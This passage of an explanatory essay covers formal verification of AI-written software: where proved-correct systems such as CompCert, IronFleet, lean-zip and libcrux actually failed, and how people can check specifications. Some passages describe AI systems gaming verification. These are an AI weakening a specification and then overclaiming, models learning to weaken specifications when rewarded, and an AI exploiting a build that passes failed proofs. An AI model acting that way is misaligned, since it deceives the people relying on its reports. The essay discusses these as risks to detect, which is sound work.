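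To make good use of the person's attention, a system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. TiCoder would help with the two meanings of "remove duplicates", but if every candidate splits the bill equally, there is no disagreement to ask about.

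Other researchers also see specification as the growing difficulty. Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code*, expect the bottleneck in software development to move from writing code to deciding what to build, and recommend AI models that ask users about their unstated assumptions. *The Specification Spectrum* adds that for a messy real application, a complete formal specification is often harder to write than the program. These are informed judgements, and most of Lahiri's evidence comes from small benchmark problems. His argument is strongest for software whose purpose is particular to its users, because an AI cannot work out from general knowledge alone what, for example, one group of friends considers fair.

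### Properties nearly everyone wants

Some specifications leave much less room for an intent gap. Almost everyone wants a program not to crash and not to show one customer's private data to another. These properties take few words to state, rarely change, and mean much the same to most users. Burns and colleagues propose letting users state goals such as "this data is confidential" and leave the technical details to AI.

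*FlowCheck* (2026) applies a similar idea to web applications that people build by describing them to an AI. Its rules can describe only the actions and elements that users can see and how information flows between them. The rule language is deliberately less expressive than a general specification language so that people who don't program can inspect the rules. A separate analysis then checks the application against the rules, and works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them.

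Rules that conserve a quantity are good candidates too. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking, calls them "unusually well suited" to an approach that starts with the specification. In the restaurant bill example, the shares must sum to the total. The friend who ordered nothing and the person who ordered the most would both accept that clause. They disagree only about the third clause, which makes the shares nearly equal. An AI could reasonably treat the sum as settled and ask the user about the other clauses.

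The opposing view is therefore right about a useful class of properties, but many of them cover only a small part of what people want. For example, a program can meet the requirement that it never crash by doing nothing. Short rules also leave the model gap in place, since a proof that a program keeps data private covers only the kinds of leaks that the proof's model includes.

Even a rule that most people accept may need exceptions. Suppose the program must charge people for what they ordered without letting anyone learn what anyone else spent. At a table for two, each person knows the total and their own share, so they can subtract to find the other's. No program can prevent this if the shares add up to a total that both people know. Someone has to decide how much the program may reveal, and people may disagree about that as much as they do about fairness.

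## What went wrong in software that had been proved correct

People have been proving things about protocols and programs for decades and then using them, so there is a record of what failed. A good place to look for failures is the code that connects a verified program to its surroundings. Programmers call this code a shim, and usually nobody has verified it. In the bill-splitting program, the theorem `splitBill_fair` is about a function that takes two whole numbers. In a phone app, somebody types "12.50" into a box, and a shim has to turn those characters into 1250 cents. If the shim shortens 12.50 to 12.5 and then deletes the point, `splitBill` will correctly divide the wrong amount, 125 cents.

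Faults have occurred in unverified code such as a shim, in the specification, in the model of the software's surroundings that the proof relies on, and in the tools that were supposed to check the proof.

### Two protocols whose models left something out

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the owner can read. They also use nonces, random numbers made up for one conversation:

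1. Alice sends Bob her name and a nonce Na, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob sends back Na and a nonce of his own, Nb, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice sends back Nb, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob can read the first message, so when Na comes back, Alice concludes that Bob answered. When Nb comes back, Bob likewise concludes that Alice answered. According to *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack*, the protocol should guarantee that the last message came from Alice and that only Alice and Bob know Nb.

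In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analysed the protocol with BAN logic, a set of rules for deriving what each party is entitled to believe. They derived by hand that Alice and Bob each end up believing the two nonces are secrets they share.

Six years later, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how an intruder could impersonate Alice. The attack begins when Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Mallory, a dishonest user with his own key. Mallory decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it with Bob's key and sends it to Bob, posing as Alice. Bob replies with Na and Nb, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read the reply, so he forwards it to her. Alice thinks Nb is Mallory's nonce and returns it encrypted with Mallory's key. Mallory now knows Nb and can send it to Bob, who believes he is talking to Alice.

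A proof checker would have found no error in the BAN derivation. The attack requires an untrustworthy participant, and Burrows and his colleagues had written that they did not try to deal with such participants. Other assumptions were harder to find. Bleeker and Meertens note in *A semantics for BAN logic* that several were implicit or described only informally.

Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message, so that Alice, expecting Mallory's name, would notice the switch. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, he found the attack with a program that explores every possible state of a small system, and used the same program to show that the repaired protocol resists it. He then proved that if the small system is secure, so is a system of any size.

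A larger model failed in Wi-Fi, where two groups had each proved half of what users needed. When a phone joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that this handshake produces a secret key. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that their result holds even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as it never uses the same nonce twice with one key.

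Vanhoef (2017) showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* how to make a phone reuse nonces. When the third handshake message arrives, the phone replies with the fourth and then installs the key. If the fourth message is lost, the access point resends the third, and the phone installs the key again. This resets the packet counter that supplies the nonces. An attacker only has to block the fourth message.

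The consequences follow from how the encryption works. It uses the key and the nonce to generate a stream of bits k, and combines k with the message p to give c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Combining anything with k twice restores the original. If two packets use the same key and nonce, they have the same k, so

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

An attacker who can guess p₁, which may be a routine request with a predictable form, can calculate p₂. The handshake theorem remains true because the attacker never learns the key. The encryption theorem also remains true, but it assumes a condition about nonces that no longer holds. The handshake proof didn't establish that condition because it didn't cover when the phone installs the key.

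Checking the two parts together took much more work because the WPA2 standard is over three thousand pages long and its mechanisms affect each other in subtle ways. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* describes the first model detailed enough to detect Vanhoef's attacks. Before that, vendors had patched their devices without a formal argument that the patches worked.

### Faults at the edge of the verified code

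CompCert is a C compiler that comes with a proof, in Rocq, that the machine code it produces does what the C program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that have only one permitted meaning, so if a program gave different results when compiled with different compilers, there was a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had some, including CompCert.

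Six of CompCert's bugs made it silently produce wrong code. One affected a function that returns the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. The compiled function returned 0, apparently because CompCert treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. All six bugs were in the front end, which reads the C program and prepares it for the verified stages, so here the verified stages correctly compiled a comparison that was already wrong.

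Two further bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One of the processor's instructions has 16 bits for a number, which must therefore lie between −32,768 and 32,767. The model omitted this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction, and the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

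The largest collection of such faults is in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues. They spent over eight months studying IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs: 11 in or around the shims, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. They found none in the protocols the servers use to reach agreement, which are notoriously hard to get right.

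The shim bugs are ordinary programming mistakes. Verdi's servers save a snapshot of their state after every thousand events. The shim erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another part of Verdi's shim used line breaks to separate commands, but let clients put line breaks inside their data. A client could make the server carry out several commands by sending one carefully written request.

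Chapar shows that an error in unverified code can't always be clearly separated from a false model. Its proof assumes that the network delivers messages reliably, but its unverified shim sent them by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make an old value overwrite a newer one. The developers replied, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the model describes, but the shim was supposed to make it behave that way.

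One crash occurred inside a function that Rocq had generated from verified code. The theorem about the function did not cover memory use. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory while listing what the server had missed.

File systems have the same weakness. In 2015, researchers at MIT published FSCQ, a file system with a proof that it recovers from any sequence of crashes without losing data. Mohan and colleagues reported in *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (2018) that a crash could destroy data a program had written to a file, even after the program had asked FSCQ to save it permanently. The fault was in unverified code connecting FSCQ, which runs as a Haskell program, to code in C.

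### lean-zip

AI wrote most of the verified code in the next case, lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, built it in two months with about 660 sessions of Claude Code. Its main theorem is that compressing any data up to a given size and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. In a June 2026 slide, Lean's developers wrote that the AI had "proved the code correct", with the theorem printed underneath.

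By then Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug in Lean's kernel, had tested lean-zip for bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the experiment. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might give up if it learned the code was verified, then asked Claude to find faults. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that run other software on random and deliberately malformed input. They ran lean-zip 105 million times in about 19 hours.

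They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two faults elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives. It used the size given in an archive's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean released up to then. To store n bytes, the runtime sets aside n + 24, because it needs space for its own records. A 64-bit computer counts only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again from zero, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then sets aside only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever lies next to them in memory. Attackers often use such errors to take control of a computer.

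The theorem also covers less than "correct" suggests. In a Hacker News discussion of the experiment, *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), one reader noted that the theorem does not apply to files that lean-zip's own compressor didn't make. Those are the files an attacker would send. Taken alone, the theorem would even hold for a program whose compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. The project has other theorems about the compression format, but someone told only about the main one would not know they were needed.

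### Wrong specifications and checks that failed

The two specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found did no damage, because the programs did more than their specifications required. IronFleet's servers ignore a request they have already carried out, which matters because a network may deliver a message twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers confirmed that the specification didn't require the feature, but did not accept that this was a bug, since they had known about it and used a definition of consistency that leaves it out. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. In Chapar, an example program checked a condition it had just ensured, so the check could never fail.

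The tool bugs were more alarming. IronFleet's build program ran the verifier on each file but stopped reading its report at the line that gave the number of errors, so it missed a later message that the prover, which does the actual reasoning, had crashed. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet crashed every time because it came with incompatible libraries. Together, these two bugs made any program pass, including one with a plainly false assertion. Because of the third bug, a user who interrupted the verifier on Linux or macOS got a report of no errors. None of these faults was in the code that reasons about proofs, unlike the Lean kernel bugs of 2026.

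The same kinds of failure caused a public quarrel in 2026 about libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a message counter in hpke-rs returned to zero after about four billion messages, so the library reused its nonces, the same mistake that exposed Wi-Fi users.

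Kobeissi's company published its first findings on 5 February. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He acknowledged two of the bugs, one of which he had introduced himself, and stressed that libcrux was a young library with much unverified code. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code and that he would be interested to hear of one.

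*We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, describes three errors. The first was in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. At one point the standard multiplies a number x by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. If division always rounds down, adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing gives the same result. Cryspen's specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down and belongs in the reverse operation. For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and Cryspen's specification gives 832.

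The second specification error was a missing conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial. In both cases Cryspen's program was right and only the specification was wrong. Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would have shown only that the program matched the wrong definition. But no proof could have shown that, because the program and the specification give different answers. Anyone who tried to finish the proof would have got stuck and found the error. Nobody did, because Cryspen's build accepted that part of the proof without checking it. (Symbolic Software also overstates the first error a little, by describing the two formulas as different on every input. For d = 11 and x = 0, both give 0.)

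The third bug was a false lemma, under which a function that returns values between 0 and 4095 could return only 0 or 1. The build skipped slow proofs by default, including this lemma's. Symbolic Software found no automatic process in the project that turned the check on, yet Cryspen's documentation listed the file as fully verified.

Bhargavan had written that Cryspen reruns its verification before accepting any change. Symbolic Software's account is hostile, but on this point it is more convincing than his general description because it cites particular files and lines. Bhargavan is more convincing about the consequences. The program behaved correctly in all three cases, so the only harm was that users got a wrong idea of what Cryspen had checked. The bugs that caused failures were in unverified code, as he would have predicted.

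A few days later Symbolic Software reported a fourth error of this kind. Cryspen had stated as axioms what certain processor instructions do, and its axiom for a multiplication instruction was wrong, which undermined every proof that used it. In the same post, Symbolic Software also reported two faults in how libcrux checks digital signatures, which Cryspen fixed in March, crediting the finder.

Later in the year, Kobeissi examined the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust programs into the language Cryspen uses for its proofs. In *Verification Facade* (2026), he describes ways the translation can change a program's meaning, so that the theorem is about a slightly different program from the one people run.

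### The cases by place of failure

The table counts the faults in these cases. It leaves out a handful of bugs that only made CompCert itself crash.

| Place of failure | System | Faults | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Needham–Schroeder protocol | 1 | The analysis left out dishonest participants |
| Model | WPA2 | 1 | The handshake proof did not cover installing a key twice |
| Model | CompCert | 2 | A number in a processor instruction had no size limit |
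| Model | libcrux | 1 | An axiom misdescribed a processor instruction |
| Specification | IronFleet, Chapar | 2 | One allowed requests to run twice; one check could never fail |
| Specification | libcrux | 2 | Two formulas differed from the published standard |
| Tools | IronFleet | 3 | The prover could not start, and failed or interrupted runs could count as successes |
| Tools | libcrux | 1 | The build skipped the proof of a false lemma |
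| Unverified code | CompCert | 6 | The front end misread C programs |
| Unverified code | Verdi, Chapar | 11 | The shims mishandled messages, disks and limits on memory |
| Unverified code | FSCQ | 1 | A crash could destroy saved data |
| Unverified code | lean-zip | 2 | The archive reader and Lean's runtime mishandled huge sizes |
| Unverified code | libcrux, hpke-rs | 9 | Various, including reused nonces and missing checks on keys |

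Unverified code accounts for 29 of the 42 faults, even though there is often little of it. Fonseca and colleagues note that the interface components where they found their bugs typically have a few hundred lines, while the three systems have between 20,000 and 54,000. Bhargavan reports that HACL*, an older cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, people found two errors in its specifications, but bugs in the unverified C were more common.

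### Evidence that verification reduces bugs

Yang and colleagues ran the same testing tool, Csmith, on verified and unverified compilers, which is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Compilers have a middle stage that rearranges a program to make it faster, and mistakes there are common. Csmith found 49 bugs in this stage of GCC and 75 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. It found none in the same stage of CompCert, which is verified. After CompCert's developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end, about six years of processor time with Csmith turned up no case where the new version produced wrong code. GCC and LLVM are much bigger and attempt more ambitious optimizations, which accounts for some of the difference, but a difference this large is hard to explain without the proof.

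Fifteen years later, the results for lean-zip look much the same. Reading about them reminded John Regehr (2026), who helped create Csmith, of his own experience with CompCert.

Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Eight months of searching found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are far larger and have far more users to report bugs. Comparing protocol bugs is fairer, though still rough.

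Proving a program correct also uncovers bugs before anyone relies on it. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls everything else, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Klein and colleagues verified it in Isabelle. They reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that testing and use had found 16 defects in its C code, and that the proof then uncovered another 144.

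seL4's developers also publish a list of what their proofs assume. The hardware has to work as its manual describes. A small amount of hand-written assembly code has to be correct, as do the code that starts the system and the handling of the processor's caches. Devices that can write directly to memory have to be trustworthy or under control. The proofs don't rule out leaks through timing, where one program learns a secret from how long another takes. In 2009 the list also included the C compiler, and Yang and colleagues pointed out that a faulty one could undermine the whole proof. The developers later removed this assumption for some processors by proving that the compiled code matches the C.

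Listing a proof's assumptions doesn't make them true. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown, an attack that let programs on many Intel processors read memory that the hardware was supposed to protect. No proof about C code could have prevented it. But a reader of seL4's list would have known at once that its proofs gave no protection against this sort of attack, while someone who relied on Cryspen's table of verified files would have been misled.

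Kobeissi makes a similar point by comparing libcrux with a verified cryptographic library from Amazon. He found the same types of failure in both, but Amazon was better at running its proofs automatically and documenting what they cover. So his criticism is mostly of how people describe verification, and Cryspen has accepted some of it. Bhargavan announced clearer documentation in his February post. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* reports that he later admitted to The Register that "we did not do great" with the company's security notices.

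### What the record cannot show

These cases show where verified systems fail but not how often, since most are known only because something failed. Nobody keeps a list of verified programs that have run for years without trouble. The studies of compilers and distributed systems are partial exceptions, because the researchers chose what to test before they knew what they would find. They found at least one fault in every verified system they tested, but they tested only four, and three of those were research prototypes.

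The shares in the table also depend on how people looked for bugs. Fuzzers detect crashes and wrong answers, so they are good at finding faults in shims, but they can't find a specification that is too weak if the program behaves correctly anyway. IronFleet's servers never ran a request twice, so the gap in its specification was found only because somebody read the specification and then deliberately broke the program. Specification errors are therefore probably more common than 4 in 42. Kobeissi looked for places where a proof stopped or nobody had run it, which is a sensible way to find bugs but doesn't give a good estimate of how common they are.

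### Should AI-written specifications fail in the same places?

Much of the pattern in the table arose because each additional proof took months, so people left shims and file readers unverified. AI can make proofs faster and less expensive. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which verified two cryptographic libraries in 11.4 hours for $467, without changing the code that runs. At that speed and price, people could also verify lean-zip's archive reader and many of the shims, which might eliminate much of the largest group of faults.

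CryptoProver covers only the portable version of the code, not the versions that use special processor instructions to work on several numbers at once. Cryspen's false axiom was about an instruction of that kind, and the decryption failures in Signal came from code that replaced such an instruction on processors that lack it. To verify such code, someone has to write down what the processor does, and an AI can misread a manual as easily as Cryspen did. The models of networks, disks and hardware will therefore keep failing in the same ways, though an AI could also test each assumption against the real device, which people seldom had time to do.

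People also supplied CryptoProver's most important specifications, which describe what each library must do, and a library of trusted facts. The AI wrote the internal specifications and the proofs. An error in an internal specification usually does little harm, because the proof of the main theorem would fail if the parts didn't fit together. That protection is lost when an AI also writes the main specification.

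Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified part of a program can fail only if the program contains an error and the specification or the checker contains a second error that hides the first. This is rare if the errors are independent. Suppose the programmer misreads a requirement one time in ten, and whoever writes the specification independently makes the same misreading one time in ten. Both will make it one time in a hundred. But if a single AI reads the requirement once and writes both the program and the specification from that reading, both will contain the same mistake one time in ten, and the proof will still succeed. Cryspen's wrong formula was easy to detect in principle because the program did not contain the same mistake.

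AI-written projects will therefore probably have fewer faults in unverified code and a larger share in the main specification, where tests are least likely to reveal them. There is little direct evidence for this so far. Both faults in lean-zip were outside the verified code, as in the older cases, but it is only one project, with an unusually simple and readable specification. An AI under pressure to report success might also come across a flaw like the one in IronFleet's build program, which passed everything when the prover crashed. CryptoProver's designers prepared for this by using mechanical checks to block false successes wherever they could, instead of telling the AI not to cheat.

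AI also makes the remaining faults easier to find. Fonseca and colleagues took more than eight months to find 16 bugs, while Claude found both bugs in lean-zip in a weekend. But Claude was looking for crashes, and that search wouldn't catch a program that correctly implements the wrong specification.

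## How a person can check a statement and a summary without reading the proof

To find out that a program correctly implements the wrong specification, someone has to examine the specification itself. It is usually much shorter than the proof, but most users can't read Lean, so they need indirect ways of examining it. Suppose an AI replaces the three clauses of `Fair` with one, which requires only that the shares sum to the total:

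```
def SumOnly (T n : ℕ) (s : List ℕ) : Prop := s.sum = T
```

It proves that its program meets `SumOnly` and tells the user that the program splits any bill fairly.

### Settling the statement before the proof exists

A person can write the formal statement, or approve a draft of it, before anyone tries to prove it. If a tool such as Comparator then holds the statement fixed, an AI that fails to prove it can't quietly weaken it. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a formalization system that rejects any proof that changes even one character of the theorem statement.

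Settling the statement early doesn't prevent honest mistakes in it, and experts make many. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) report that they spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand and reviewed every statement in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the files and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In seven other papers, they found that the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team corrected all of these before releasing the collection, and nobody has reported another faulty statement since.

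### The round-trip check

A round-trip check translates the formal statement back into ordinary language and compares the result with what the person asked for. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, describe a tool that does this in two steps:

1. One model receives the formal statement and the definitions it uses, but not the person's request. It describes in plain English what the statement guarantees.
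2. Another model, the judge, receives the request and the description, and decides whether they promise the same thing. It does not see the formal statement.

For the theorem about `SumOnly`, an accurate description would be something like this:

> For any total and any number of people, the program returns a list of whole numbers that add up to the total.

This description doesn't mention how many shares the list contains or how nearly equal they are. Anyone who asked for a fair split can see that something is missing. The describing model couldn't fill in the word "fairly" because it never saw the request. For the same reason, Theo removes the comments from Lean code before a model describes it. A definition named `Fair` would also give a strong hint, so such names are worth replacing with neutral ones.

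The user can also catch an overclaim by comparing the same description with both the original request and the AI's summary. If the description matches the request but the summary contains a stronger claim, the theorem is fine and the summary is wrong.

Amster and colleagues give an example of a specification with one wrong index. The request was for a program that removes the first element of a list, but the specification required the result to contain everything from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The program met this faulty specification, so it passed verification. A blind description of the specification read "all elements except the last one", and the judge spotted the difference from the request at once.

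The check fails when the description leaves out a detail that matters. For example, a model may describe a definition by its usual meaning and overlook an odd case, such as Lean's rule that dividing by zero gives zero. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that round trips are not always a reliable sign that the original translation was right, and describes a stricter comparison that splits both texts into clauses and checks that each clause has a counterpart in the other text. Even a perfect round trip only compares the theorem with the request, so it can't reveal a mistake in the request itself, such as asking for equal shares and forgetting the friend who ordered nothing.

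### Testing the specification

Instead of describing a specification, one can check which outputs it accepts. For a bill of 100 cents and three people, both specifications accept the correct answer, 34, 33 and 33. They differ on some of the wrong ones:

| Wrong output | `SumOnly` | `Fair` |
|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | rejects | rejects |
| 34, 33, 33, 10 | rejects | rejects |
| 100, 0, 0 | accepts | rejects |
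| 50, 50 | accepts | rejects |

The third line is enough to expose `SumOnly`, and the user doesn't need any Lean to understand it.

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) measured how well this works on specifications of small programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Other researchers had already labelled the specifications wrong, weak or strong by hand. Each program came with three correct examples. Lahiri's tool altered each correct output in up to five ways and used the prover to check whether the specification still accepted it. With a few exceptions, the specifications labelled strong rejected more than 66% of the altered outputs and the weak ones rejected fewer.

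Some of the exceptions came from mistakes in the labels. At least three specifications labelled "strong" were too weak. One was meant to define the largest difference between two elements of a list, but it accepted any number at least that large. Others came from mistakes in the examples, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25. The tool could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications when Lahiri wrote, so the results may favour simple specifications.

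The score depends heavily on which wrong outputs are tested. Lahiri's tool altered a list by dropping an element or inserting a random number. Either change to the list 34, 33, 33 would almost always alter the sum, so `SumOnly` would reject nearly everything and get an excellent score. To show what `SumOnly` misses, somebody has to think of testing an output that moves money from one person to another, which leaves the sum unchanged.

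A more powerful test is to write a deliberately bad program and try to prove that it meets the specification:

```
def onePays (T n : ℕ) : List ℕ := [T]

theorem onePays_ok (T n : ℕ) : SumOnly T n (onePays T n) := by
  simp [SumOnly, onePays]
```

This program ignores the number of people and returns a single share for the whole bill. Lean accepts the one-line proof that `SumOnly` permits this for every bill, not just one of 100 cents. An AI can search for such programs automatically. According to Amster and colleagues, the AlphaVerus system does this because a model rewarded for producing verified code will otherwise learn to weaken its specifications.

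### Proving consequences

Many theorems in pure mathematics have no program or output to test, but one can test their definitions by deriving facts that should follow from them. Before Theo uses a new definition, it lists well-known properties of the concept and tries to prove them in Lean. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare this to unit tests, the small checks programmers write for each part of a program.

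For the restaurant bill, one such fact is that two people who split 100 cents pay 50 each. This follows from `Fair`, which requires the two shares to sum to 100 and differ by at most one. They can't differ by exactly one because their sum is even, so they must be equal. The fact doesn't follow from `SumOnly`, which also allows shares of 100 and 0.

Stating a consequence in plain words can also reveal an intent gap. For example, `Fair` implies that everyone pays something whenever the bill is at least one cent per person. A person who reads that may well remember the friend who ordered nothing but would still have to pay.

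Looking for unwelcome consequences can also uncover a theorem that is almost vacuous. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Lean project on statistics. The theorem concerns a series of random gains and losses, each averaging zero given everything known beforehand. An early Lean version also required each gain or loss to be known beforehand. The average of a known amount is the amount itself, so the theorem covered only the case where every gain and loss is zero. The developers later corrected the condition.

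A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the definition may be wrong, or it may be right but awkward to work with, or the prover may be too weak. A wrong definition can also pass every test if it has all the properties somebody thought to check.

### Trying to prove or refute the statement cheaply

Before anyone attempts the real proof, an AI can test a formal statement by briefly searching for a very short proof or a counterexample. A three-line proof of a famous open problem, or a counterexample to a published theorem, suggests that the formal statement is wrong. Google DeepMind's regular runs of provers on its collection of open problems serve as this kind of check. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, includes a search for counterexamples in its automatic audit of AI-written proofs.

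The audit of the *Annals* theorems relied partly on this method. The models were told in their prompt to test special cases and not to attempt the paper's full proof, but also that finding a simpler proof or a disproof "would be a wonderful outcome". In one theorem, the upper bound contains the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, its logarithm is 0, so the bound is zero, but the quantity it is supposed to limit is positive. The paper had not stated that ℓ must be at least 2.

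Quick attempts to prove or disprove a statement are good at catching ones that are false, trivial or vacuous, but they miss a statement that differs from the intended one and is about as hard to prove. For example, they would miss the version of Hales's theorem in which the constant may depend on the packing, because proving it still takes nearly all the work of proving the original. A quick proof is also only a warning that the statement may not be the intended one, since some theorems really are easy.

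### Comparing two formal versions

Two people or AI systems can translate the same request separately, and a prover can then try to show that the results are equivalent. For example, a second author might define a fair split as one in which T % n of the n people pay T / n + 1 cents and the rest pay T / n. This is equivalent to `Fair` when n is above zero, but not to `SumOnly`, which allows the output 100, 0 and 0.

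Any two theorems that Lean has proved are logically equivalent, because both are true. In that sense, Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. A proof that two theorems are equivalent is therefore informative only if it is short or does not use the theorems' own proofs. When Amster and colleagues reworded Lean theorems for their experiments, they kept a rewording only if a fixed list of tactics could prove it equivalent to the original.

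Researchers often compare a new formal version with a trusted one, which an ordinary user doesn't have. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equivalence score that works without a trusted version. Amster and colleagues also mention a system for legal texts that translates a statute into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. An automatic prover then decides whether the two formal versions agree.

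If two versions disagree, one of them may be wrong, or the original sentence may have two reasonable readings, in which case only its author can choose between them. *PaperFormalizer* describes a system that handles such ambiguities. When the context settles what a sentence means, the system records its reading as a clarification, which the author can change. When the context doesn't settle it, the system stops and asks in ordinary mathematical language. Its developers tried it on one of their own statistics papers. It recorded 94 clarifications and raised four points that only they could settle, such as whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size.

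Agreement between two versions is weaker evidence than disagreement, since two AI systems may both take "fair" to mean "equal". Asking the author can also fail, because someone who clicks through 94 clarifications without reading them hasn't really approved them.

### How accurate AI judges are

In 2026, several groups measured how well an AI can decide whether a formal statement matches an ordinary sentence. Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs, each a request and a formal statement in Lean, Isabelle, Rocq or Dafny. In some pairs, they or earlier researchers had introduced a fault. In about a third, the formal statement had been reworded without changing its meaning, so a judge couldn't succeed just by noticing signs of editing.

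They compared the round trip with a single model that saw both the request and the formal statement. Averaged over faulty and correct pairs, the single model was right 80% to 84% of the time, depending on the language. Giving the model a list of harmless rewordings and common faults raised this to 83% to 89%. The round trip was right 88% to 93% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues tested judges on 197 more realistic statements from 18 Lean projects. They found candidates by searching each project's history for corrections, so many of the faults were real mistakes people had made. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 83% of the time with a short prompt.

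These averages hide a choice between missing faults and raising false alarms:

| Test | Method | Faulty statements caught | Correct statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amster and colleagues, Lean pairs | One model sees everything, with the list | 96% | 71% |
| Amster and colleagues, Lean pairs | Round trip | 88% | 87% |
| Qiu and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol, short prompt | 81% | 86% |
| Qiu and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol, structured prompt | 93% | 54% |

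On Lean, the round trip had a better average than the single model because it raised fewer false alarms, but it missed almost three times as many faults. A person who can investigate the extra false alarms might prefer the single model.

The advantage of the round trip also shrinks with better judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91% and 95% when it saw everything at once. Adding a blind description raised its scores by at most four points, and by less than one point once it also had the list. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, Mathesis, in which the round trip did clearly worse than a direct comparison. Mathesis used an older model and statements written by AI systems, whereas many of the faults in the *claimcheck* pairs are artificial. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of these faults are simple, easily noticed negations of the theorem. The round trip therefore seems to be a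 useful check, particularly with weaker models, but not a replacement for direct comparison.

LeanTrail, the system described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, matches a paper's definitions and theorems with a Lean project and reports how much of each the project covers. On 98 items from three projects, its accuracy was 91.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. Half of the items had no counterpart in either the Lean code or the project's written plan, which is fairly easy to notice. Despite their similar accuracy, the two models can be very different to rely on. When Gemini labeled an item fully formalized, it was wrong 18% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognized only about half of the fully formalized items.

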